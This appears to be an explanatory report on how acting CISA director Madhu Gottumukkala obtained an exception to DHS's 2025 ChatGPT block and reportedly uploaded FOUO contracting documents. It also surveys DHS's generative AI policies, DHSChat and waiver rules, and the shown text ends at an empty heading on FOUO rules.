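# The ChatGPT access exception given to acting CISA director Madhu Gottumukkala in 2025

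## What happened, and who was involved?

In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had permission to use ChatGPT while CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), blocked it for most of its employees. The permission drew public attention on January 27, 2026, when Politico, citing four unnamed DHS officials, reported that Gottumukkala had uploaded sensitive but unclassified contracting documents to ChatGPT's public version. By the officials' account, retold in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), the uploads set off automated security warnings, and DHS then reviewed whether they had exposed government information. CISA confirmed the permission and called the use "short-term and limited". DHS has published no findings from the review, and in February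 2026 it moved Gottumukkala to a different job.

### CISA, DHS and their two technology chiefs

CISA, created in 2018, helps defend the computer networks of federal civilian agencies and critical infrastructure such as pipelines and the financial system. In his written testimony to a House committee, *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, Gottumukkala (2026) described the agency as the operational lead for federal cybersecurity. He said that in 2025 it issued three emergency directives to protect federal networks from serious flaws and expanded the software its analysts use to watch for intrusions in near real time. It also works with every federal department on common security policies. A lapse in handling sensitive files by the head of this agency is therefore more awkward than the same lapse elsewhere in government, whatever the files contained.

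DHS includes agencies as different as CISA and the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers. These agencies need different systems, so CISA has a chief information officer (CIO) to run its own IT, while a CIO at DHS headquarters is responsible for technology across the department. CISA's leadership list as of June 1, 2025, shows Robert Costello as its CIO. Antoine McCord was the CIO for DHS. Gottumukkala reportedly took his request for ChatGPT to Costello's office, the Office of the Chief Information Officer (OCIO), and McCord reportedly helped assess the damage afterward.

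### Madhu Gottumukkala

Gottumukkala came to government late in a career of more than 24 years in information technology, most of it at private companies. Kristi Noem, then governor of South Dakota, made him the state's chief technology officer in August 2024 and promoted him a month later to CIO, a job that included running the state's technology bureau, according to StateScoop. To protect state information, South Dakota banned state employees from using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI chatbot, during his tenure, according to Government Technology's *South Dakota CIO Leaves Behind a Culture of Innovation*. That ban was similar to the rule that kept DHS staff off ChatGPT.

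Noem became Secretary of Homeland Security in January 2025 and that spring chose Gottumukkala, who went on to request the exception, as CISA's deputy director. CISA's press release credited him with overseeing technology and cybersecurity programs across South Dakota. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive later wrote that he had no cybersecurity leadership experience before he took charge of CISA. Both descriptions can be true, since security is one of a state CIO's many duties.

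Gottumukkala became acting director because CISA had no permanent director. Jen Easterly, the last Senate-confirmed director, left in January 2025, as did her deputy, Nitin Natarajan. President Trump nominated Sean Plankey to lead the agency, but Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon held up the nomination to force the release of a 2022 report on security weaknesses in US telecommunications, as Nextgov/FCW's *South Dakota CIO to become deputy director at CISA* (2025) reported. Bridget Bean, CISA's executive director, ran the agency in the meantime.

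Sources disagree about when Gottumukkala replaced Bean. HSToday's *Madhu Gottumukkala Named New Deputy Director of CISA* gave Friday, May 16, 2025, as his start date as deputy director, and a notice on the South Dakota governor's website gave the same day as the end of his state job. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he arrived at CISA the following Monday, May 19, and took over the acting director's duties from Bean on arrival. Some accounts say he became acting director on May 30, which is hard to reconcile with SiliconANGLE (2025) already calling him acting director on May 27. The later date may come from an email he sent to staff on May 22, which gave May 30 as the day several other senior officials would leave, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top CISA division chiefs depart amid broader agency reduction plans* (2025).

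May 19 is the better-supported date. The difference matters somewhat to the exception because Gottumukkala reportedly asked for ChatGPT soon after he arrived. If he was acting director from his first day, the OCIO received the request from the head of its own agency rather than from a new deputy. His official CISA biography, *Dr. Madhu Gottumukkala*, listed him as both acting director and deputy director.

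The agency he took over was losing leaders and staff. Cybersecurity Dive, citing the same staff email, reported that five of its six operational divisions and six of its ten regional offices would have lost their top leaders by the end of May. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported that CISA lost at least a third of its staff to buyouts and early retirements over the year to February 2026. Costello and Spencer Fisher, the chief counsel, stayed on, and both were reportedly involved in the events of August.

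### Three terms

"For official use only" (FOUO) is a marking that DHS puts on information that is sensitive but not classified. Staff are supposed to keep marked documents from the public, and the documents vary widely in importance.

Public ChatGPT is the version of OpenAI's chatbot that anyone can use, while OpenAI sells other versions to organizations and governments. TechRepublic noted that OpenAI receives whatever users upload to the public version and may use it to improve the chatbot's answers to other people.

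DHS built a chatbot called DHSChat for its own employees and configured it so that what they type or upload stays inside federal networks. An employee who wanted help with a contracting document could therefore use DHSChat without sending the document to an outside company, though it might not have done the job as well as ChatGPT.

### The sequence of events

CISA's account comes from Marci McCarthy, its director of public affairs, who emailed statements to reporters, including Weslan Hansen of MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The accounts of the uploads, the alerts and the review come from anonymous officials who spoke to Politico. The right-hand column of the table shows which points come from CISA, which from the anonymous officials, and which from ordinary press reporting.

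| Date | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | DHS blocks ChatGPT for most employees; a department memo that month deals with commercial AI tools | Official, for the memo; CISA also confirms that it blocks ChatGPT by default |
| May 19, 2025 | Gottumukkala arrives at CISA and becomes acting director | Press report by Cybersecurity Dive; CISA's website gives the title by June 1 |
| Soon after his arrival | He asks CISA's OCIO for access to ChatGPT | Three anonymous officials, via TechRepublic |
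| Up to mid-July 2025 | He uses ChatGPT under a temporary exception | Official: McCarthy's statement |
| Summer 2025 | He uploads FOUO contracting documents, at least four by one count | Anonymous officials |
| August 2025 | Security alerts lead to an internal review and to meetings about the files | Anonymous officials |
| January 27, 2026 | Politico publishes its report; CISA confirms the permission | Public record |
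| February 26, 2026 | DHS reassigns Gottumukkala to its headquarters | Statement from a senior DHS official, unnamed, via Axios |

An unnamed source can still give the department's official position, as the official in the last row did when confirming the reassignment. Politico's four officials, by contrast, described events that the department had not disclosed.

### The reported uploads and alerts

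According to The American Bazaar (2026), all four officials told Politico that none of the files was classified and that they included CISA contracting documents marked FOUO. *CISA Acting Director's ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims* (Pandagle, 2026) reports at least four documents, while TechRepublic's fuller account gives no number. Neither outlet identified the contracts or reported what Gottumukala wanted ChatGPT to do with them. This is a large gap because a draft statement of work for office furniture and a description of the tools that protect a federal network could both carry the same marking, but the harm from sending them to OpenAI would be very different.

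McCarthy confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT with permission, but disputed when he last used it. In the remarks that outlets published, she neither confirmed nor denied that he had uploaded FOUO files.

According to the officials, cybersecurity sensors detected the uploads in August 2025 and generated several automated warnings. One official said a number of these came in the first week of the month. Such warnings are meant to stop the theft or accidental disclosure of government material from federal networks. If the officials are right that the files reached ChatGPT, the warnings recorded the transfer but did not prevent it. The August date is also hard to reconcile with CISA's statement that Gottumukkala last used the tool in mid-July.

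Pandagle credited the discovery to an internal audit rather than sensors. The two accounts could both be true if an alert prompted someone to review the records. But the sensor account is more closely attributed, and Pandagle's wording is imprecise on several points. For example, it reported that four officials described the access request, while TechRepublic and The American Bazaar both reported three.

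### The internal review

After the alerts, senior DHS officials began an internal assessment of whether the uploads had damaged government security and whether Gottumukkala had broken department policy. Two of Politico's sources said the matter went up to DHS itself. That may reflect how seriously the department took it, as TechRepublic suggested. A simpler reason is that Gottumukkala was the head of CISA, so his subordinates were badly placed to judge him.

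Two officials said Gottumukkala met senior people at DHS to review what he had uploaded. Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, and McCord reportedly helped assess the possible harm. Gottumukkala also held meetings with Costello and Fisher at CISA about the incident and the proper handling of FOUO material. Public TV, an Indian news outlet that summarized Politico's report, dated those meetings to August.

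None of the four men has confirmed any of this in the published accounts. Mazzara and Costello did not respond to requests for comment, and reporters could not reach McCord or Fisher, according to TechRepublic. Their part in the review is therefore known only from the anonymous officials.

The officials who spoke to Politico were describing a man who had enemies at the agency. Gottumukkala had tried to remove Costello as CIO, but other political appointees stopped him. At least six career employees had been put on leave after a polygraph test that he reportedly failed and that DHS called "unsanctioned". Politico's sources may have had no part in either dispute, but the hostility is a reason to give less weight to their opinions of him than to the details they gave, such as the marking on the files and the month of the alerts. DHS could check those details against its own records.

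According to TechRepublic's summary of DHS policy, any exposure of sensitive unclassified information should lead to an investigation of its cause and effect and then a decision about discipline, so a review does not by itself show that the uploads did serious damage. Possible penalties range from retraining or a formal warning to the loss of a security clearance.

TechRepublic reported that it was unclear what conclusions, if any, the reviewers had reached, and DHS has published none since. Senator Charles Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on February 5 to ask for an unredacted copy of the findings and every document he had uploaded. Grassley also asked whether anyone had requested that OpenAI remove the files. The letter is an official record of the allegations but not independent evidence for them, because Grassley took the account from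 Politico and his first question was whether it was accurate.

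## Why did DHS block ChatGPT in May 2025?

DHS probably blocked ChatGPT because officials suspected that employees were putting sensitive information into it, and because the department had its own chatbot they could use instead. The first reason comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, and the second is an inference from what DHS told staff to use after the block. For about a year and a half before the block, the department had encouraged employees to try ChatGPT, provided they gave it only public information.

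### The 2023 policy

Eric Hysen, then the CIO of DHS, signed Policy Statement 139-07, on commercial generative AI tools, on October 24, 2023. He wrote that DHS "must enable and encourage DHS personnel to responsibly use commercial products", according to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*. He suggested using the tools to write first drafts for a person to review, research public material and prepare briefings, and said he had found them valuable for such work himself. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, had tried ChatGPT in his private life soon after its release and asked Hysen how the department could benefit from it.

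President Biden's executive order on AI, also from October 2023, similarly discouraged agencies from banning such tools outright, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security employees expressing ‘good interest’ in using public generative AI tools*.

Hysen's approval came with conditions. DHS kept a list of approved tools, which included ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat, Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Staff could use them only on "open-source information", meaning publicly available information. Employees first needed a manager's permission and then had to attend a training session, which DHS held weekly in late 2023. MeriTalk reported that they also had to complete the department's annual courses on cybersecurity and on protecting personal information.

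DHS explained how it chose the tools in a privacy impact assessment, a document in which a federal agency sets out a technology's privacy risks and how it will address them. In the November 19 assessment, DHS (2023) described the tools as products "not procured for use for specific Department missions". They were general-purpose services that staff could use for everyday work, rather than tools bought for a particular job such as screening cargo.

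Each tool had to go through a four-step process before DHS conditionally approved it. Over those steps, according to MeriTalk, the department analyzed the tool individually and considered:

- what employees might use it for
- privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and other legal issues
- its security
- the company's terms of service.

The terms of service govern what the company may do with whatever a user types. Hysen told FedScoop that DHS was working with the companies to get terms suited to government use.

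The assessment also listed more than a dozen privacy risks, with a remedy for each. One was that staff would mishandle personal information in a chatbot's answers. DHS rated this risk only "partially mitigated", because the remedy was to train staff and require them to follow the rules. It rated the risk of inadequate training as mitigated, because staff had to take an annual course on generative AI before using an approved tool.

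Nearly all of these protections depended on the employee. The four-step process could establish that ChatGPT was acceptable for public information, but it could not stop someone from pasting in a nonpublic document. Hysen said that DHS was not specifically tracking how much employees used each tool. This made the policy easy to run and quick to start, but it made misuse hard for the department to notice.

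DHS's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found related weaknesses in an audit that became public in early 2025. The auditors credited DHS with progress on AI oversight but found that it had no formal plan for carrying out its AI strategy, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. Biometric Update reported in another article on the audit that DHS had a framework for judging the accuracy, security and privacy of commercial tools but did not oversee their use well enough. Staff had to take the training and sign rules of behavior. The audit may have made the policy harder to defend a few months later, though no source links it to the block.

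### DHSChat

The 2023 policy also limited how useful ChatGPT could be. Much of what DHS employees read and write is not public, and the department's rules barred them from entering it into a commercial chatbot, even for routine tasks. DHSChat was meant to let them use a chatbot for that work.

Michael Boyce, the director of the department's AI Corps, announced the chatbot on December 17, 2024. Boyce (2024) wrote in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* that it was available to all of the roughly 19,000 employees at DHS headquarters and to selected pilot users in ten of the department's operating agencies. Employees could use it to summarize long documents, write code and automate repetitive work such as data entry. Mayorkas also expected it to help them "draft vital reports", according to Government Executive's *DHS launches internal GenAI chatbot to leverage non-public data* (2024).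 Boyce hoped to add an internal library that staff could query about DHS policies and data.

DHS built DHSChat internally, using the same AI technology as the commercial chatbots. DHS runs it inside a secure environment, so documents uploaded to it don't go to OpenAI the way they do with public ChatGPT.

A department can build a closed chatbot using an existing language model and computers it does not own. In 2023 Hysen described experiments with proprietary and open-source models on shared commercial clouds, the department's own cloud infrastructure and its own hardware. Any of these setups could keep inputs within the department if DHS controlled who received and stored them. An employee could still enter material that a closed system is not cleared to hold, or share an answer with a colleague who should not see it.

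Boyce presented DHSChat as an addition to the commercial tools. By then, thousands of employees had taken the training and were using ChatGPT, Claude and similar products with public information. In early 2025, an employee at headquarters could therefore use ChatGPT for public material and DHSChat for nonpublic material. This division was sensible in principle, but it required employees to sort their documents correctly every time, when a more familiar product was just as easy to open.

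### The May 2025 memo

Antoine McCord became the CIO of DHS in March 2025. He had worked at the defense technology company Anduril, in the Marine Corps and in the intelligence community, according to *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency* (Wilkinson, 2026). He was also the department's acting chief information security officer, so he was in charge of both the technology that staff used and its security.

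In May 2025 McCord issued a memo that withdrew the approvals DHS had given under Hysen and ordered restrictions on access to commercial generative AI tools. He defined these as generative AI products available to the general public, a description that fits ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude and DALL-E. Employees also had to cancel any paid subscriptions.

The definition depends on who can get a product much more than on the model inside it. DHS could therefore keep DHSChat while blocking ChatGPT, although the two used similar technology. A version of ChatGPT sold only to governments would also seem to fall outside the definition, but DHS would still have to approve it before staff could use it.

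Reuters gave the most specific account of what prompted the block. Its report, which Pakistan Today republished in full as *Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in US government, raising conflict concerns*, cited two unnamed people who said that DHS officials abruptly shut off all commercial AI tools in May because they suspected workers of improperly using them with sensitive data. Staff could still use the department's internal chatbot. DHS did not respond to Reuters' questions.

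The two people described suspected misuse, and Reuters did not report how many employees were involved, what they had uploaded or whether anyone had confirmed the misuse. The Independent and other outlets repeated the claim, but they took it from Reuters and so add no evidence. The claim is still plausible, because the 2023 policy had left employees to police themselves and some of the thousands who used the tools were likely to make mistakes.

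Efforts to promote Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, may also have some bearing on the timing. Reuters' sources said that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting team, had spent the previous two months telling DHS officials to use Grok. DHS had not approved it, and a department spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees toward any particular product. A ban on all publicly available tools would have covered the public version of Grok without naming it. But nobody in the report gave this as the motive, and Reuters could not determine whether the shutdown had stopped DOGE from promoting Grok.

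The change in national AI policy is a weak explanation for the block. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but his administration wanted agencies to use more AI. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in April to speed up adoption and write a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI. OMB sets management rules for federal agencies. DHS therefore blocked the best-known AI products a month after the White House had asked for faster adoption. This is less odd given that DHS had DHSChat, so it could restrict public tools and still say that its employees had AI.

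GAO's report also makes the dates confusing. Published on July 29, 2025, it still listed DHS among the agencies that allowed commercial tools only with public information, which had been the rule under Hysen. GAO had begun its work in June 2024 and probably collected this description before McCord's memo. DHS had no comments on the draft GAO sent it. The Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, had by then told its members that the old rule no longer applied.

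### How the Coast Guard applied it

On June 25, 2025, the Coast Guard told its members that they could no longer use commercial tools such as ChatGPT for work because of a new DHS policy (Murray, 2025, *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*). They had to stop immediately and cancel any subscriptions.

The notice listed three government systems as replacements. DHSChat had just become available to everyone in the Coast Guard, and members logged in with their military identity cards. The Army's CamoGPT and the Air Force's NIPRGPT had been available for some time. The Coast Guard is a military service as well as a part of DHS, which helps explain why it could use them. Civilian agencies such as CISA may not have had the same choice.

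Murray justified the switch on grounds of security and convenience and did not mention misuse by employees. The replacements worked much like commercial chatbots but provided a secure environment for sensitive material. DHSChat let a user upload up to 20 documents, save conversations and share a workspace with up to ten colleagues. The Coast Guard held optional training sessions on DHSChat, starting the day after the notice. Members had to accept each system's rules of behavior before using it and were responsible for checking its answers for invented facts, faulty reasoning and citations to nonexistent sources.

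The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* allowed all three systems to handle FOUO documents and controlled unclassified information, the wider federal category for sensitive material that is not secret. Only DHSChat could also handle personal information, law enforcement material and sensitive details of transportation security, and even it could not take controlled information with special designations. An employee who moved from ChatGPT to DHSChat could therefore use AI for more kinds of work, at least if DHSChat's answers were good enough.

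### Was the block complete when Gottumukkala arrived?

The block was probably not in force across all of DHS when Gottumukkala arrived on May 19, 2025, although it seems to have been working at CISA soon afterward. Reuters' sources dated the block to May without giving a day, so it could have come shortly before or after he started.

The Coast Guard's late-June notice telling members to stop using commercial tools at once is only weak evidence that its network still let them reach ChatGPT that month. The notice suggests that the change took weeks to spread, since there would have been less need for it if every commercial tool had been blocked since May. But even an agency with a complete block would need to tell people about the rule, because a block only stops work computers from opening a website. It doesn't stop an employee from asking ChatGPT a work question on a personal phone, and it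 doesn't cancel a subscription.

CISA has confirmed that it blocks ChatGPT by default. Gottumukkala reportedly asked the agency's OCIO for access soon after he arrived, so the site was probably already blocked on his computer.

Some people at DHS may have lost ChatGPT before they got DHSChat, the department's internal tool. The Coast Guard gave DHSChat to all members only around the time of the June notice, six months after the launch at headquarters. Reuters' sources said that DHS staff still had the internal tool after the shutdown, but they did not say that every employee in every agency could use it. If CISA's staff were still without DHSChat in May, a request for ChatGPT would have looked more reasonable, but it is unclear whether they were.

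### What DHS staff may use in late 2026

The evidence suggests that DHS employees may use government-run tools such as DHSChat for work but need an exception to use public ChatGPT. The latest direct confirmation of the block is CISA's January 2026 statement, which covers only CISA. There is no sign that DHS has since reopened public chatbots to its staff in general or withdrawn DHSChat.

When DHS ended the 2023 policy, it said it was drafting a replacement. OMB gave agencies until December 29, 2025, to issue detailed policies on the acceptable use of AI, according to the National Law Review. It is unclear whether DHS ever finished the replacement. CISA was still describing a default block a month after the deadline, which suggests that any new policy had not changed the basic rule for ChatGPT.

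Directive 139-08, the department's general policy on using and buying AI, is a poor match, although it is the most obvious candidate. DHS issued the first version in January 2025, four months before McCord's memo. It listed prohibited uses and set rules for how the department and its agencies should govern AI, as FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reported. DHS revised the directive in September 2026 but kept most of that content, according to Wilkinson's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). The changes that Wilkinson described, including the removal of language on equity and a new requirement to share AI code across the government, do not concern public chatbots.

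The department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on particular uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer could lift a ban indefinitely without telling Congress or the public, and without an independent check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff. DHS added this power more than a year after Gottumukkala got his exception, so the exception cannot have been based on it.

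The rule for DeepSeek is much plainer. In October 2026, DHS ordered civilian federal agencies to remove it immediately, citing possible malware and the transfer of data to servers in China (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). The worry about data leaving federal control resembles the one behind the ChatGPT block, but the DeepSeek order applies well beyond DHS and also involves a risk from a foreign government.

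Meanwhile, parts of DHS are building more closed systems. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is developing STELLA, a platform that would give its staff access to large language models through the agency's own secure cloud, according to *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026). ICE had expected to first release it in summer 2026, but a DHS inventory in July listed it as not yet deployed, and in September the agency said it was still deciding which models to use. McCord will probably have left DHS before STELLA is deployed, since two people familiar with the matter told FedScoop in August that he was leaving.

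## How did Gottumukkala get permission?

Gottumukkala requested ChatGPT soon after he arrived, and CISA's OCIO reportedly approved the request. CISA says the access was authorized, while one anonymous official says he forced the agency to provide it. Both could be true, because the head of an agency can pressure staff into granting a formally valid approval. It is less clear whether the OCIO could approve the request without DHS.

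### The request and the approval

Officials cited by TechRepublic said Gottumukkala made the request personally. CISA has not said who approved it. McCarthy told Hansen only that Gottumukkala "was granted permission". The claim that the OCIO granted a temporary exception comes from press accounts, such as Lacsina's *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT* in Gulf News.

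Lacsina added that the office did so "as part of an initiative to explore AI tools". That would make the request look much more routine, as if the acting director had joined a trial CISA was already running. But Lacsina gave no source for this, and neither TechRepublic nor Hansen mentioned such an initiative. The claim may be a loose reading of McCarthy's statement, in which McCarthy also mentioned CISA's commitment to "harnessing AI". Lacsina misquoted another part of that statement, changing "short-term and limited" to "temporary and limited". There is no good reason yet to believe that the exception was part of a pilot program.

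McCarthy said that other people had the same kind of access, under a temporary exception "granted to some employees". She did not say how many there were or what jobs they did.

### Pressure or an ordinary approval?

The claim that Gottumukkala applied pressure comes from one official, who told Politico that he "forced CISA's hand into making them give him ChatGPT". TechRepublic reported no refusal, threat or overruled objection to support this. The official may have seen one of these, or may have inferred pressure from Gottumukkala's rank. Costello's office worked for Gottumukkala, so even a polite request would have been hard to refuse. Gottumukkala's attempt to remove Costello is weak evidence of pressure, because it came later and nobody has linked it to ChatGPT.

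CISA's point that other employees also got exceptions weakens the charge only if some of them got theirs before Gottumukkala, because he would then have used a process already available to his staff. If CISA created the exception for its new acting director and extended it to others afterward, the official's version becomes more believable. McCarthy gave no dates for the other exceptions.

Internal records could show whether Gottumukkala's exception was an ordinary approval or was granted under pressure. Records of an ordinary approval would normally show a stated work need, some review of the risks, and the same conditions for him as for everyone else. Signs of pressure would include a written objection that someone overruled, or looser terms for him than for his staff.

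Senior officials at DHS have also obtained exemptions without any apparent pressure. In 2014 the department blocked personal email sites such as Gmail on work computers because its CIO's office had traced almost half of all attempts to compromise its networks to webmail. Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, and 28 other officials kept their access for more than a year. Government Executive's *Top Homeland Security Officials Under Fire for Personal Email Use* (2016) quoted an email in which an aide said Johnson checked his account every day and asked whether a colleague could "add his computer to the waiver list".

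The colleague agreed within minutes, according to *New Homeland Security Records Reveal Top Officials Were Exempted from Strict Ban*, a press release from Judicial Watch, the conservative group that sued for the emails. The department's director of legislative affairs also got a waiver, on the grounds that some congressional staff wanted to send her "political information" without using government email. DHS withdrew the officials' access in July 2015, within a day of a Bloomberg report about it.

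Gottumukkala's request was easier to justify than Johnson's, because ChatGPT can help with work, while Johnson wanted to read personal email. But Johnson's staff seem to have deferred to his rank without anyone pressing them, and the same may have happened at CISA.

### Could CISA approve it alone?

There is no public procedure for exempting someone from McCord's May 2025 memo. The nearest guide is Directive 4300A, DHS's policy on protecting sensitive computer systems. An early version set out detailed rules for waivers (DHS, 2011), but these may have changed by 2025.

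Under the 2011 rules, an agency within DHS could ask for a waiver when it temporarily could not follow the policy. The request went first to the agency's chief information security officer (CISO) and then to the department's CISO, who made the decision. The agency had to explain the operational need, how it would reduce the risk and its plan for getting back into compliance. For someone who wanted ChatGPT, that plan might have been to move to DHSChat by a certain date.

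A waiver normally lasted six months at most, though the agency could apply to renew it. The head of the agency had to approve any request that would take the total past a year. The directive used "exception" for permanent departures from policy, so CISA's "temporary exception" would have counted as a waiver. McCarthy may have been using "exception" in its everyday sense.

These rules were mostly about systems with security weaknesses, so they are a slightly odd fit for a person who wants to open a blocked website, but DHS did apply the directive to websites. Judicial Watch identified Directive 4300A as the source of the webmail ban, and Nextgov's *Oversight Committee investigates DHS senior staff for improper email practices* (2016) reported that the department's CISO had final authority over waivers from it.

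If that was still the rule in 2025, CISA's OCIO could review Gottumukkala's request and pass it on, but only DHS could grant it. The decision would have fallen to McCord as the department's acting CISO. He would have been approving an exemption from his own memo, and in August he would have helped assess the damage from access he had allowed. No published account says he approved the request.

There are some reasons to think that CISA could act alone. McCord's memo may have let each agency's CIO make exceptions. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) summarized CISA's statement as describing an exception from the agency's own block. The 2011 directive also put each agency's CISO in charge of its firewall rules, which suggests that CISA's staff could have unblocked the site without technical help from headquarters. But they may not have had the authority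 to do so, and a department-wide restriction would mean little if every agency could exempt its own leaders. The request probably needed approval from DHS, but it is unknown whether DHS gave it.

The webmail case also gives reason not to assume that DHS followed its written rules. The policy called for a documented request to the CISO. The aide instead wrote to the chief of staff of the department's management office, and Johnson later said that his waiver came from the CIO, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *DHS Secretary*. The officials called their permissions "informal waivers". Representative Jason Chaffetz, then chair of the House oversight committee, wrote that nothing in the directive justified the waivers and that they made senior officials appear to consider themselves "above the rules".

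A waiver that followed the rules would have left a written record. Applicants at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, use the *Waivers and Exceptions Request Form* to state which rule they want to depart from, how that rule affects the agency's work, and whether they are requesting a first waiver, a second waiver or a permanent exception.

No comparable document for Gottumukkala is public. CISA and DHS have not disclosed who approved his exception, when or why they did so, or any written terms. The number of other employees with exceptions is also unknown. Grassley asked for the approval records in February 2026.

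### How other agencies write their rules

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies, issued an interim policy for a very similar arrangement in June 2023 (Cooper, 2023, *GSA Issues Interim Rule for Controlled Access to Generative AI*). GSA blocked public chatbots on its network and devices but allowed exceptions for job-related research and for questions that involved only public information. Applicants had to describe their planned use on a form and acknowledge a rule against exposing internal federal data.

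GSA's security office was responsible for the block and the process for approving exceptions, which could cover one person or a whole group. The policy also stated that GSA monitored internet traffic, including traffic to public chatbots, so an employee with an exception could still expect monitoring. According to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, the agency later canceled the policy and replaced it with a broader AI directive, so its current rules may be different.

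The Interior Department's generative AI policy of February 2026 has no exception procedure and little need for one. The policy, McMaster's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, allows staff to use public chatbots as long as they enter no sensitive data and no other guidance prohibits the tool. Employees judge whether a document is sensitive from its markings, or ask if they are unsure. DHS took a similar approach in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. Under a policy like Interior's, Gottumukkala could have used ChatGPT without asking anyone, though he would still have had to keep sensitive files out of it.

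### How a block, an exception and an alert fit together

Blocking a website and watching for leaks are usually separate jobs, often done by separate software. The example below illustrates general practice, not CISA's system.

1. An agency sets its web filter to block AI chatbots for everyone. An analyst asks to use ChatGPT to summarize published regulations, and the security office approves this for 30 days.
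2. An administrator adds her account to a group that the filter exempts and sets a date for her removal.
3. She opens ChatGPT. The filter finds her name in the group, lets the connection through and records it. A colleague who tries the same site sees a message that it is blocked.
4. A week later she uploads a draft contract with "For official use only" in the footer. The filter lets her through again, because it checks only who she is and which site she wants.
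5. A second program, which looks for sensitive data leaving the network, scans the file and finds the marking. Depending on its settings, it either stops the upload or lets it go and alerts the security team.

An agency might choose alerts over automatic blocking because these scanners make mistakes. A public training manual that explains FOUO contains the same phrase as a sensitive contract, so blocking every match would interrupt a lot of harmless work. But by the time anyone reads the alert, the chatbot company already has the file.

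The analyst in this example had permission to use ChatGPT and still set off an alert. The warnings that officials described in August 2025 are therefore compatible with CISA's statement that Gottumukkala's access was authorized. If his files did reach ChatGPT, CISA's detection software was probably set to send alerts rather than block uploads, or it failed to block them.

The removal date matters too, because access ends only when the agency restores the block. If the administrator had not set a date, the analyst could have kept using ChatGPT after her 30 days were up, until somebody noticed.

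### What "DHS controls" could mean

McCarthy said Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", but she did not explain what the controls were. "Control" is a broad term in federal security. The 2011 version of Directive 4300A used it for management decisions about risk, procedures that people carry out, and protections built into software. Both a signed promise to follow the rules and a program that scans uploads could count as controls.

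The table lists the likeliest possibilities.

| Possible control | What it would do | Evidence that CISA used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named users | Open ChatGPT only for people with an exception | Strong: McCarthy said that CISA blocks the site by default and that some employees had exceptions |
| Time limit | End the access on a set date | Partial: McCarthy called the exception temporary, but CISA has given no end date |
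| Logging | Record when a user visits the site and what passes through | Indirect: the reported alerts suggest that some monitoring was running |
| Data-loss detection | Scan uploads for sensitive material, then block them or send an alert | Anonymous officials described automated warnings |
| Limits on content | Forbid the user from entering nonpublic information | None for this exception, though GSA's policy and DHS's 2023 policy both had such a rule |
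| Training or a signed agreement | Make sure the user knows the rules | None for this exception, though DHS required both under its earlier policy |
| Account settings | Stop OpenAI from using the conversations to improve its models | None |

The controls with the best evidence would do the least to keep a sensitive document out of ChatGPT. A list of named users and a time limit reduce how many people can make a mistake and for how long. Logging and alerts help an agency discover a mistake afterward.

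CISA may also have had logging and data-loss detection on all its computers before Gottumukkala asked to use ChatGPT. If so, McCarthy's phrase may mean only that the usual monitoring stayed on while he used it, with no extra safeguards for a tool the department had just decided was too risky for most of its staff.

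## Did the permission cover the documents he uploaded?

The permission probably did not cover the documents, if the anonymous officials described them correctly. CISA has confirmed that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT. No public source shows that anyone allowed him to put For Official Use Only (FOUO) documents into it, and DHS's rules on such documents suggest that he was not allowed to.

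An exception from the default block lets an employee reach a website, but whether the employee may upload a particular document there depends on what it contains and who will receive it. DHS's 2023 policy, for example, let staff use ChatGPT only with public information. Gottumukkala's exception could have had the same limit.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote in *CISA Leadership's ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing* that Gottumukkala "was authorized to upload" FOUO contracting materials. McCarthy's statement for CISA does not mention documents in the part quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*, or in the longer extract in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*.

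Public Citizen's only stated basis for the authorization was his "special permission" to use the chatbot, so it probably mistook that for permission to upload the documents. In the same statement, J.B. Branch, its advocate on Big Tech accountability, called the upload "a fireable offense", which would be harsh if somebody had authorized it, but he put part of the blame on failures of procurement and governance.

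### The FOUO rules

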